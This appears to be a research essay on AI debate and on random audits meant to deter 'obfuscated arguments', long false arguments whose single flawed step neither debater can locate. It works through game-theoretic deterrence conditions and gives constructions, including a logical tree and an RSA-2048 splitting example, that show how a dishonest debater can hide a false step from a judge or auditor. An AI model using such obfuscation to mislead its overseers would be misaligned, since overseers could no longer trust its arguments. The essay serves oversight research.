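# Audit Probability and Detection Probability for Obfuscated Flaws in AI Debate

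## Debate, obfuscated arguments and the proposal to audit

AI debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides which of them wins. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, both systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

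A single debate of this kind proves little, because the losing side may have argued badly. The method is supposed to work through training. A developer runs many debates between copies of the same system and rewards the winner each time, so the system gradually learns to do whatever wins. Irving and his co-authors base their hopes for the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty wins more often than dishonesty and training favours it. They let both systems defend the same answer. Experimenters usually fix the roles instead, so that an honest debater defends the answer it believes correct and a dishonest debater defends one it believes false.

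### How a debate finds a false step

A long argument is structured like a tree, with the answer at the root. The sub-claims that support the answer are one level down, and each rests on further sub-claims, until the tree ends in leaves simple enough for the judge to check directly. The whole tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one branch. The opponent picks a doubtful sub-claim, the defender supports it with smaller ones, and they repeat this until they reach a leaf.

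Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can then settle the dispute by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

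A mathematical example from Irving and colleagues shows more clearly that debate relies on the opponent being able to locate an error. Suppose a debater misstates how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The rules require it to give a count for each half of the range as well. At least one of those counts must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater must then split that half, and so on, until the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge does almost no work, but the opponent has to know at every split which half has the wrong count.

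In the theory behind the proposal, the opponent always does know, because both debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge with modest resources can then settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Real systems have limited computing power, and Irving and his co-authors offered the result only as an analogy.

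### Human debates on physics questions

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the game with people in place of the AI systems. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two debaters who understood the physics of a question argued in front of a judge who did not. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but that most people get wrong. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

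Free-form debates did not get there, even with bright and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak part of the argument. So the team broke arguments into explicit claims and made each round about one of them. That exposed a different trick. A dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one round and the ice plus its air bubble in another, whichever suited. The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater puts questions to a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds and so cannot adjust its definitions to fit. (With human debaters they had to approximate this.)

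One problem remained after these repairs. Barnes debated herself on a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But in the dishonest role she could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure drops where a fluid moves faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. In the honest role she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

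In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct arguments of the same sort for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branch points, a reader cannot tell which half of the tree contains the mistake, and they knew of no easy way to find it short of examining every node. By then they had also tightened their choice of judges, after online workers gave careless verdicts. A judge had to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly, but also get at least one easy physics question wrong so that the debates would still be hard.

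The evidence is weaker than its influence on later work might suggest. Barnes told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in April 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can generally construct obfuscated arguments. The team had written some such arguments and, after reviewing them, judged that a practised debater could produce more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. Obfuscation "emerged naturally" among people who were only trying to win, which they take as a sign that training might also move toward it unprompted.

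Later human experiments don't settle the matter, because they didn't test obfuscated arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue over questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, against 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is a real success for debate, but both debaters had the whole story, so an honest debater who searched for the relevant passage could expect to find it. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater overlooked an available argument or piece of evidence. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would find nothing to quote, however hard it looked.

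### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know is false, although neither knows where the flaws are. A few flawed steps are enough to make the argument invalid, and it is so large that no simple way of walking through it is likely to find one. An honest debater can at best reply that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

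The dishonest debater's ignorance of which step is false matters as much as its opponent's. If it knew, cross-examination might bring that knowledge out. In an obfuscated argument, however, the dishonest debater knows that its answer is wrong but is no better able than anyone else to locate the false step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two very large primes. Recovering those primes is extremely hard, but quick tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without revealing any of its factors. Both debaters can therefore be certain that RSA-2048 has prime factors without being able to name one.

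The dishonest debater claims that it has none. It chooses a number X such that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be below or above X. It then makes two sub-claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. Together they imply the conclusion. The honest debater knows that at least one sub-claim is false but not which.

Taken literally, the split needs a small repair. A product of two different primes always has one factor below its square root and one above, so a debater could always name a false half. If both sub-claims cover only the numbers up to the square root, which is as far as the search needs to go, exactly one is false and finding it is hard again. The honest debater must know which side of X the smaller prime is on, which is already part of the factorisation. Each further correct answer, with a new X inside the false half,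 narrows the range again, and roughly a thousand in a row would determine the prime exactly. An honest debater who could reliably identify the false half could therefore factor RSA-2048. One who guesses has an even chance at each split, and so about one chance in a thousand of still being on the right branch after ten splits.

This debate has the same structure as the prime-counting debate, except that the opponent no longer has unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the complexity theory of debate, describes how the dishonest debater can divide the whole range into many intervals at once, rather than in halves, and claim separately that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater can only check every interval, which eliminates the saving that debate was meant to provide.

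Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest side can argue soundly that a primality test shows the number to be composite and that a proof shows the test to be reliable. The proof is fairly short, and any error in it would be far easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. An honest debater might well get this across to a judge, who could then treat the lack of any known error as good evidence for the proof but no evidence for the claim about factors. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on a computation known to be very hard. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because they have no such obvious warning sign.

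### Why the judge sees nearly the same thing

Suppose now that the honest debater makes a long argument in which every step is sound and the conclusion depends on nearly all of them. The dishonest debater says that the argument contains a mistake it cannot locate, and that the chance of a mistake is too high for anyone to trust the conclusion. An honest debater would say the same thing against an obfuscated argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether the risk of a flaw is low enough to accept it. Spot checks hardly help the judge tell the two cases apart, because a checked step is always correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

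Small disagreements about single steps then decide the outcome. In the honest physics trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up for comparison, less than half of the tree contained around 30 nodes, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between near certainty and 96 percent. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps, and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument holds with a probability of about 74 percent. At 96 percent per step, that probability falls to about 29 percent. A lay judge would have to distinguish 99 percent from 96 percent on an unfamiliar point of mechanics, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too difficult.

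They looked for other marks of dishonesty and found none that held up. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how its author reached a belief, but the same is often true of an honest expert's argument, because the expert works by intuition and must build a separate argument for a lay audience. Length and complexity don't distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones either. An expert may well sense that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find such an argument fishy, because arguments from energy tend to be simpler, while in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge usually lacks that sense too, so an honest debater who rightly suspects an argument still has to explain why.

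The 2019 rules presumed an argument correct if the opponent could not exhibit a flaw, which lets a dishonest debater win by obfuscating the flaw. Reversing the presumption, so that a general doubt is enough to reject an argument, lets a dishonest debater defeat any sound argument that happens to be long. Newer protocols, including the one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and another from Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, avoid both problems by requiring arguments that do not depend on a few sub-claims, but this excludes some sound arguments.

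### Auditing a random share of debates

A different remedy keeps the rules of debate but lowers the expected reward for a dishonest win. The developer audits a random sample of finished debates, examining each one much more closely than a judge could, with more time, expert help or computing power. If the developer then rejects the winning argument, the debater who made it receives a heavy penalty. Auditing every debate would take too many resources, but a debater that cannot predict which debates the developer will audit has to account for the possible penalty in all of them.

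Economists and game theorists have long studied this idea as the inspection game, in which an inspector pays for each inspection and the other party weighs the profit from a violation against the risk of being caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this model to AI oversight, with one AI system solving tasks and another auditing it. Simulations in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) offer some support for light audits. Checking one randomly chosen claim in a report kept wrongful approvals well under one percent, about as rare as with a full audit of four claims. However, those reports consisted of a few claims that an auditor could test one at a time against fixed constraints, and the simulated audits caught a substantial fraction of the false ones. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, contains a great many claims, nearly all of them true.

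Whether audits can deter obfuscation depends on five quantities. The audit probability, α, is the chance that the developer audits a given debate. The detection probability, δ, is the chance that an audit condemns a flawed argument. The false alarm rate, φ, is the chance that an audit condemns a sound one. The gain, G, is how much more reward a debater can expect from a flawed argument than from its best honest one, before any penalty. The penalty, F, is everything the debater loses when an audit condemns its argument, including the forfeited win. Roughly, deterrence requires the expected penalty, αδF, to exceed G.

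The difference between α, the probability of an audit, and δ, the probability that an audit detects the flaw, matters for obfuscated arguments. It matters less for most kinds of cheating, because an inspector who looks closely will usually see what is wrong. A developer can raise α all the way to 1 by spending more money, but more spending raises δ less reliably. If an audit condemns a flawed argument once in a thousand tries, then auditing every debate still leaves 999 out of 1,000 flawed arguments unpunished, and F has to be more than a thousand times G to make up for it. An auditor could raise δ by condemning every argument that is too long and tangled to verify. But sound arguments can also be long and tangled, so φ would rise too, and training would punish honest debaters for taking on hard questions.

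An argument is obfuscated, by definition, when two capable debaters know it has a flaw but have failed to find it. An auditor has more time and perhaps better tools. Do these advantages keep δ high enough for a workable penalty to deter obfuscation, or does δ collapse for the very arguments the audits are meant to stop?

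## How much deterrence an audit buys

An audit with a low detection probability can still deter if the penalty is high enough to compensate. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when it promises more utility than the best other use of the same time. The offence brings in an income Y and, with probability p, a punishment equivalent to losing an amount of money f. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the offence is therefore worth Y − pf, so doubling p has the same effect as doubling f.

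Becker's p is the probability that an offence ends in a conviction. For that to happen, someone must notice the offence, the police must find the offender and a court must return a guilty verdict. For a debate audit, the matching quantity is αδ, the probability that the developer audits the debate and condemns the flawed argument.

In *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to a taxpayer deciding how much income to declare. The economist Matthew Rablen regards their model as little more than a special case of Becker's. But their probability, unlike Becker's, is the chance that the tax authority investigates, so it corresponds to α. They assume that every investigation reveals the taxpayer's exact income, so δ equals 1.

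A taxpayer in their model hides some income whenever the chance of an investigation times the penalty rate on hidden income is lower than the ordinary tax rate. If the tax rate is 30 percent and the authority investigates one return in ten, the penalty rate must reach 300 percent to deter this. If investigators overlooked the hidden income half the time, the penalty rate would need to be 600 percent, but the model has no term for overlooked income. Rablen's own work treats an audit's effectiveness separately from its probability.

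Becker could merge the stages into one probability, p, because a government can raise p by spending more. A government that cared only about deterrence could push p close to 1 and set the punishment, f, above the offender's gain. If offenders care only about their average outcome, the cheapest policy is to keep p close to zero, which saves on police and courts, and make the punishment severe enough to keep pf the same. A developer has less choice, because the probability of catching a flaw, αδ, can never be higher than δ, the probability that an audit detects it, and δ depends largely on how hard the flaw is to find.

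Becker's comment on Jeremy Bentham fits this situation better. Bentham held that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker objects that a government free to choose both the probability and the severity of punishment will often want to raise or lower them together, but he accepts the rule when something outside the government's control fixes the probability.

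### The penalty that deterrence requires

Let H be the reward that a debater expects from its best honest play. A flawed argument brings an expected H + G before any penalty. With probability α the developer audits the debate, with probability δ the audit condemns the argument, and the debater then loses F. The flawed argument is therefore worth H + G − αδF, and honest play is at least as good when

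αδF ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G/(αδ).

The table gives the smallest penalty that meets this condition.

| Detection probability δ | Audit 1 debate in 100 | Audit 1 debate in 10 | Audit every debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100G | 10G | G |
| 0.1 | 1,000G | 100G | 10G |
| 0.01 | 10,000G | 1,000G | 100G |
| 0.001 | 100,000G | 10,000G | 1,000G |
| One in a million | 100 million G | 10 million G | 1 million G |

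A developer that already audits a tenth of its debates can lower the required penalty only tenfold by auditing all of them, whereas the required penalty rises without limit as the detection probability δ approaches zero.

Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, that honest play wins half the time and that obfuscated arguments always win. Then G is 0.5. If audits never miss a flaw and the developer audits one debate in ten, F must be 5, which is the forfeited win plus a fine of 4. At the same audit rate, F must be 500 if δ = 0.01 and 5 million if δ = 0.000001. If the developer takes back the win but adds no fine, F is 1, which deters only if αδ is at least 0.5.

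Over 50 debates with an audit probability α of 0.1, the chance of at least one audit is 99.5 percent. But if each audit has a detection probability δ of 0.01, the chance of at least one condemnation is about 5 percent. Repetition does not change the condition for deterrence, because the expected gains and the expected penalties both grow in proportion to the number of debates.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the same rule for a company that must show auditors a random sample of a private dataset. Someone who would gain G by cheating undetected and lose R if caught has no reason to cheat when the chance of being caught is at least G/(G + R). If that chance is 0.1, R must be at least nine times G to deter cheating. The table gives ten times because F, unlike R, includes the forfeited gain.

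Karamuk and colleagues' probability is the chance that the sample includes a bad item, which amounts to detection only if the reviewer then recognises the defect. They also show that deterrence fails quickly if the company can secretly redraw the sample and publish the most favourable draw. With five hidden attempts and a 10 percent chance of being caught in each, the sanction must be at least 99,999 times the gain. A debater that could predict which debates the developer will audit would also defeat the scheme, however high δ was.

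*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, the source of the simulations that favoured light audits, combines α and δ in a single detection probability but adds the effort of composing a report. If a misleading report takes more effort than an accurate one, that reduces the gain from cheating. (The paper's printed condition gives this difference in effort the opposite sign, which does not follow from the paper's payoffs.) An obfuscated argument may well be harder to build than an honest one, so a training scheme that penalised effort or length could lower G a little.

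### The cost of false alarms

Audits sometimes condemn sound arguments as well. Honest play is then worth H − αφF, and the condition becomes

α(δ − φ)F ≥ G.

No penalty can satisfy this condition if δ is no higher than φ. When the two are equal, the verdict is unrelated to whether the argument has a flaw, so an honest debater and a dishonest one lose the same amount on average, and the dishonest one still has its extra G. When δ is lower than φ, a higher penalty weakens deterrence because it falls more often on honest debaters. For instance, an audit that condemns every tangled argument could have a δ of 0.9 and still deter nothing if sound arguments on the same questions are tangled just as often.

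Suppose that audits condemn 5 percent of flawed arguments and 2 percent of sound ones, and that the developer audits one debate in ten. The penalty F must then be G/(0.1 × 0.03), or about 333G. Without false alarms, 200G would be enough. At 333G, a dishonest debater expects to lose about 1.67G per debate in penalties and an honest one about 0.67G. The difference is G, which just cancels the flawed argument's advantage.

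Only more accurate audits, not more frequent ones, reduce honest debaters' expected loss. At the smallest penalty that works, that loss is φG/(δ − φ) per debate, which doesn't depend on α. If the developer audits every debate, F falls to 33G, but honest debaters are audited ten times as often.

Small changes in accuracy have large effects. If φ rises from 2 to 4 percent, the required penalty triples to 1,000G and the expected loss for honest debaters rises sixfold, to 4G. In the example where G is 0.5 and honest play wins half the time, an honest debater would then expect 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 per debate, so it would do better to concede if the developer does not penalise concessions.

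Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study the same tension among lenders and schools, which score applicants partly on information that applicants can fake. When audits sometimes accuse honest applicants, overall welfare rises with audit intensity until auditing is just strong enough to deter faking, and then falls. Halving the chance of detection while doubling the penalty leaves applicants' behaviour unchanged, so the choice between frequent detection and harsh penalties depends on who is harmed by mistakes. A firm that loses nothing by wrongly accusing someone prefers rare detection and harsh penalties, while a planner who counts the harm to honest applicants prefers frequent detection and mild penalties. A developer who checks only whether flawed arguments have disappeared is in the firm's position and could easily miss the harm to honest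 debaters.

### Models that assume perfect audits

The main text of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* assumes that an audit always reveals misconduct. Its condition for deterrence is that the audit probability times the gap in reward between a good and a bad verdict exceeds the extra benefit of misbehaving. In the notation used here, the condition is αF > G, with no δ term.

Under that condition, auditing 5 percent of debates is enough if the penalty is 20G. Including the detection probability δ makes the required audit probability G/(δF). With the same penalty, this is 10 percent if audits catch half of all flaws and 100 percent if they catch a twentieth. If they catch fewer, the required probability is above 1, so the penalty fails even if the developer audits every debate.

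An appendix to the paper allows for mistaken verdicts, which gives the factor δ − φ. It also allows for answers that differ from what the system was trying to produce, as when a debater tries to be honest but makes a flawed argument. If this happens in 10 percent of cases, in either direction, choosing honesty lowers the chance of a flawed argument by only 80 percentage points, from 90 percent to 10 percent. The penalty of 333G in the example above must then rise to about 417G.

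Because audits take a lot of resources, the paper proposes a less demanding screening step. An auditing system flags suspicious answers, and a more reliable judge examines all of those plus a random share of the rest. Suppose that half of all flawed arguments reach the judge but only a tenth of sound ones do. With δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.02, the required penalty falls from 333G to about 43G. But if the screening goes wrong and the judge sees 10 percent of flawed arguments and 30 percent of sound ones, no penalty works, even though the judge is still more likely to condemn a flawed argument than a sound one when it examines them. Obfuscated arguments are hard to screen because they look so much like sound ones.

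A low δ also weakens the auditor's incentive to audit, because the auditor in this model is another system that learns from rewards. It receives a reward when the verdict goes against an answer and a penalty when the verdict clears the answer, and each audit has a cost. At δ = 0.05, even if every answer were flawed, an audit would be worthwhile only if the reward exceeded 19 times the penalty plus 20 times the cost. A developer can avoid this problem by setting the audit probability in advance, but it still has to get its auditors to work carefully.

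The paper's experiment supports the general approach but provides little evidence about hidden flaws. One language model wrote code, and another, the auditor, tried to write a test that the code would fail. In a single training run, rewards that adapted over time cut the share of incorrect solutions from 62 to 29 percent, while fixed rewards left it at about 60 percent. However, the developers could penalise even the errors that the auditor missed because they had separate tests of whether each program was correct, and nobody has such tests for an obfuscated argument.

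### A model with missed fraud

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate term for missed fraud. The system is for customers who pay a company to run a neural network but cannot see whether it used a smaller, cheaper one. The company stakes a deposit. Anyone who reruns the computation and gets a noticeably different result can open a dispute, and the two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single operation, much as debaters follow one branch of an argument tree. Random audits are a second way to catch fraud.

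The chance of detecting a fraud in this model is the share of results that someone checks times the share of frauds that a check catches. Yao and colleagues use a miss rate of 0.1 percent as an illustration. At that rate, checking 5 percent of results detects 4.995 percent of frauds. If there are no false alarms, the penalty must then be about 20 times what the company saves by cheating to deter it. If a check caught only 1 percent of frauds, the penalty would have to be 2,000 times the saving at the same rate of checking.

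A low miss rate is reasonable for the problem Yao and colleagues study, because a challenger can rerun every operation and so has a correct value to compare with wherever the dispute leads. They also attacked their own system by making small changes to intermediate results, and no attack changed the output while staying within their tighter thresholds. Neither side in a debate over an obfuscated argument has correct values to compare with.

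Their formula subtracts the false alarm rate from the overall chance of detection, which gives αδ − φ instead of α(δ − φ). This is right if φ is the chance that an honest result leads to a penalty, whether or not it was audited. If false alarms arise only in audits, the formula exaggerates their effect. In the example with δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.02, it would give 0.005 − 0.02, which is negative, so no penalty would seem to work. Yao and colleagues also require that the payment for honest work cover its cost plus the expected loss from false alarms, since honest companies would otherwise leave. Debate needs a similar condition to keep honest debaters from conceding.

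The nearest thing to an obfuscated argument in their model is "targeted cheating", in which the company alters the computation just enough to pass every check. Its payoff includes no penalty, so the only deterrent is the cost of designing the alteration. Based on their failed attacks, Yao and colleagues judge that this cost far exceeds the payment for the job. For debate, this is the case of δ = 0, in which honesty wins out only if a flawed argument already brings no net gain. Barnes and Christiano's experience with physics questions gives little reason to expect that.

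### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the debater responds to its average reward. Becker shows that offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of conviction, and those who dislike it respond more to the severity of the punishment. The difference can be very large when condemnations are rare. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required penalty is 1,000G. If the debater weighed losses by their square root, so that a loss of 100G counted only ten times as much as a loss of G, the penalty would have to be 1,000,000G. If it weighed losses by their square, about 32G would be enough.

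Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in the United States, which usually show that crime responds more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment. Those estimates are about people, whereas reinforcement learning generally pushes a system toward a higher average reward. But shrinking very large penalties before training on them would have much the same effect as a taste for risk.

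The developer also has to know δ in order to set F. If the true value is a tenth of the estimate, the expected penalty is only a tenth of G, and debaters still gain on average from flawed arguments. An estimate averaged over many kinds of flaw can be far too high for some of them. Suppose audits catch half of all ordinary errors but only one obfuscated flaw in a thousand, and ordinary errors make up nine-tenths of the developer's test cases. The measured δ is then about 0.45, and with α = 0.1 the developer would set F at about 22G. This deters ordinary errors, but the expected penalty for an obfuscated argument is only about 0.2 percent of G. Training would then push debaters toward the flaws that audits rarely catch. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes a similar warning that a judge's accuracy can drift as the systems adapt.

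Errors in φ matter most when φ is close to δ. If a developer sets F at 333G because it believes φ is 2 percent, but φ is actually 3 percent, the developer gets only two-thirds of the deterrence it needs.

The last assumption is that F can be as large as the formula requires. Severe penalties can make detection less likely. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. If raising F from 100G to 1,000G made auditors so cautious that δ fell from 0.05 to 0.005, the developer would gain no deterrence. Penalties also have limits. Yao and colleagues cannot take more than the company's deposit, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap penalties because of limited liability or law. In training, the limit is the largest penalty a system can usefully learn from.

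A cap on F sets a minimum for δ. If F cannot exceed 100G, δ must exceed φ by at least 10 percentage points when the developer audits a tenth of debates, and by at least 1 point when it audits all of them. An audit that finds one obfuscated flaw in a thousand reaches only a tenth of that 1-point minimum, even if it never condemns a sound argument.

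## How an audit searches a long argument

Three things have to happen before an audit condemns an argument for its flaw. The search must reach a false step, the reviewer must recognise that step as false, and the developer must uphold the finding as grounds for a penalty. The detection probability is the product of their chances:

δ = (chance of reaching a false step) × (chance of recognising it once reached) × (chance of upholding the finding once made).

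If the search reaches a false step in one audit out of 1,000, reviewers recognise 90% of the false steps they examine, and the developer upholds 80% of correct findings, δ is 0.00072. Even if reviewers recognised every false step they examined and the developer upheld every correct finding, δ would rise only to 0.001.

Financial auditors divide risk in a similar way. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard for sampling in audits of American listed companies, separates sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample is unrepresentative of the rest, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk includes the chance that an auditor examines a false entry and fails to recognise it, which can happen even if the auditor checks every entry.

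A correct finding may not justify a penalty. In the PCAOB standard's example, a payment that lacks the required approval may still be a proper payment. A false sub-claim can likewise be a slip that makes no difference to the conclusion, and a debater will want the chance to replace it. Allowing this is dangerous when the argument is obfuscated, because the debater can defend the same point with a new obfuscated argument, and the search has to start again.

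Under the auditing standard, auditors must consider whether a misstatement comes from error or fraud, because fraud calls for a wider investigation. But the dishonest debater in an obfuscated argument doesn't know which step is false, so each false step looks like an honest mistake when taken alone. A developer that required proof of intent would therefore uphold almost no findings. It has to penalise any false step that invalidates the argument, whatever the debater knew, even though this will also penalise some honest debaters for their mistakes.

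### Checking steps at random

Suppose an argument has N steps, k of which are false, and a reviewer checks m steps at random. Each check misses the false steps with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of reaching at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

Under the formula, the reviewer can pick the same step twice. A reviewer who never repeats a step is slightly more likely to find a false one, and if only one step is false, that reviewer's chance of finding it is exactly m/N.

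When an audit checks only a small part of an argument, its chance of reaching a false step depends on the share of steps that are false, not on the argument's length. If 5 percent of the steps are false, 59 random checks have a 95 percent chance of reaching one, whether the argument has ten thousand steps or a billion. If a million-step argument has one false step, 59 checks reach it about once in 17,000 audits, and a 95 percent chance takes 950,000 checks.

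Financial auditors can often work with small samples because a company's accounts can contain minor errors and still be broadly right. The PCAOB standard makes an exception for items that could each be serious enough to matter alone. If an auditor cannot justify accepting any sampling risk for such items, the auditor should examine all of them. When an argument's conclusion depends on every step, each step is such an item, because a small error in any one can invalidate the conclusion. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, describes a sign error that forced the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026.

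A reviewer who randomly samples the leaves of an argument tree cannot find a case that the argument skipped, just as an auditor who samples a company's recorded bills cannot find a bill that nobody recorded. The reviewer must also check that each group of sub-claims implies the claim above it. If every split produces two sub-claims, this nearly doubles the number of items to check, because a tree with N leaves has N − 1 splits.

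The shape of the tree also affects which leaves an audit is likely to reach. If an auditor starts at the root and tosses a coin at each split, every leaf has an equal chance of being reached only if the tree is balanced. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and every split separates one leaf from all the rest. The auditor then reaches the last leaf about once in 2^999 attempts, so a flaw hidden there would almost never be found. To give every leaf an equal chance, the auditor can require balanced trees or choose each branch with probability proportional to the number of leaves below it.

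### A tree with exactly one false leaf

A reviewer would find the flaw far more efficiently than by random checking if they could work out which half of the tree contains it, then which quarter, and so on. Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic in which this narrowing is impossible for anyone who cannot determine whether the claims at the branch points are true.

Let Q be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The notation "A ⇒ Q" means "if A, then Q", which logicians count as false only when A is true and Q is false. The debater picks some claim A that, as far as anyone can tell, has an even chance of being true, and makes two sub-claims:

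- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ Q

Together, (1) and (2) imply Q. If A is true, (1) is true and (2) is false, and if A is false, the reverse holds. So exactly one of them is false, and anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

The debater then defends each sub-claim with two more. For (1) it picks another even-chance claim, B, and for (2) another, C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ Q)
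- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ Q)) ⇒ (A ⇒ Q)

Claim (1.2) is logically equivalent to "if B is false, then A is true". So A follows from (1.1) if B is true, and from (1.2) if B is false. Both claims are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, (1.1) when B is true and (1.2) when B is false. Claims (2.1) and (2.2) split "A ⇒ Q" in the same way, with C in place of B.

| The facts | Probability | The only false leaf |
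|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1/4 | (1.1) |
| A false, B false | 1/4 | (1.2) |
| A true, C true | 1/4 | (2.1) |
| A true, C false | 1/4 | (2.2) |

The debater can repeat this to any depth. A true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false, so there is exactly one false claim at every level. If each new claim has an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the false claim is equally likely to be on either side of each split. After 20 rounds the tree has 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves, and any of them is equally likely to be the false one. A reviewer who checks 1,000 leaves finds it in about one audit in a thousand, even if certain from the start that it is there.

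A real audit needs leaves that are easier to check than the claims above them, and the construction has none. To see that B ⇒ A is false, a reviewer must know that B is true and A is false, and those were the hard questions to begin with. The factoring example does have such leaves. Nobody can quickly check that RSA-2048 has no factor in some huge range, but a single division shows whether a particular number is a factor.

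For ordinary arguments, Barnes and Christiano describe a looser strategy. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if the opponent doesn't challenge it. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false claim.

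The odds in such an argument are unlikely to be exactly even, and even a small bias helps an auditor a great deal. Suppose an expert can guess the false side of each split 60 percent of the time. If the expert checks the 1,000 likeliest of the 1,048,576 leaves, the chance of reaching the false one is about one in 80, compared with about one in a thousand at even odds. If an auditor has the tools to settle the first ten splits, only 1,024 leaves remain, and 1,000 checks will almost certainly reach the flaw. An obfuscated argument is safe from an audit only if the auditor, even with extra time and computing power, cannot settle the questions that the debaters could not.

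### Many shallow audits or a few deep ones

Now suppose the auditor has no such insight and can make an average of 100 checks per debate. It can spread them evenly across debates or save them for a few thorough audits. If one leaf among 1,048,576 is false, the choice makes no difference to αδ, assuming for now that reviewers never make mistakes and the developer upholds every correct finding.

| Policy | Checks per audit | Detection probability δ | αδ |
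|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every debate | 100 | About 1 in 10,500 | About 1 in 10,500 |
| Audit 1 debate in 100 | 10,000 | About 1 in 105 | About 1 in 10,500 |
| Audit 1 debate in about 10,500 | All 1,048,576 | 1 | About 1 in 10,500 |

An audit that checks m of the argument's N leaves finds the flaw with probability δ = m/N. The overall chance of catching the flaw, αδ, is then αm/N, where αm is the average number of checks per debate. An exhaustive audit raises δ to 1, but if the average number of checks is fixed, it must be so rare that deterrence still requires a penalty of about 10,500G. Lowering the penalty to 100G would take an average of more than 10,000 checks per debate, however the auditor distributed them.

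Shallow audits are better if the argument has several fatal flaws. With 100 false leaves instead of one, 100 checks on every debate make αδ about 1 in 105, while exhaustive audits still give 1 in 10,500. One false leaf is enough to condemn an argument, and an exhaustive audit makes most of its checks after finding the first one.

One advantage of exhaustive audits is that they can clear an argument. If an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an argument has a single false leaf, 100 clean checks lower that to 49.998 percent, while a clean exhaustive audit by a perfect reviewer lowers it to zero. Deep audits also make better use of preparation, since a reviewer who has to learn an unfamiliar subject before the first check can use that knowledge for ten thousand more.

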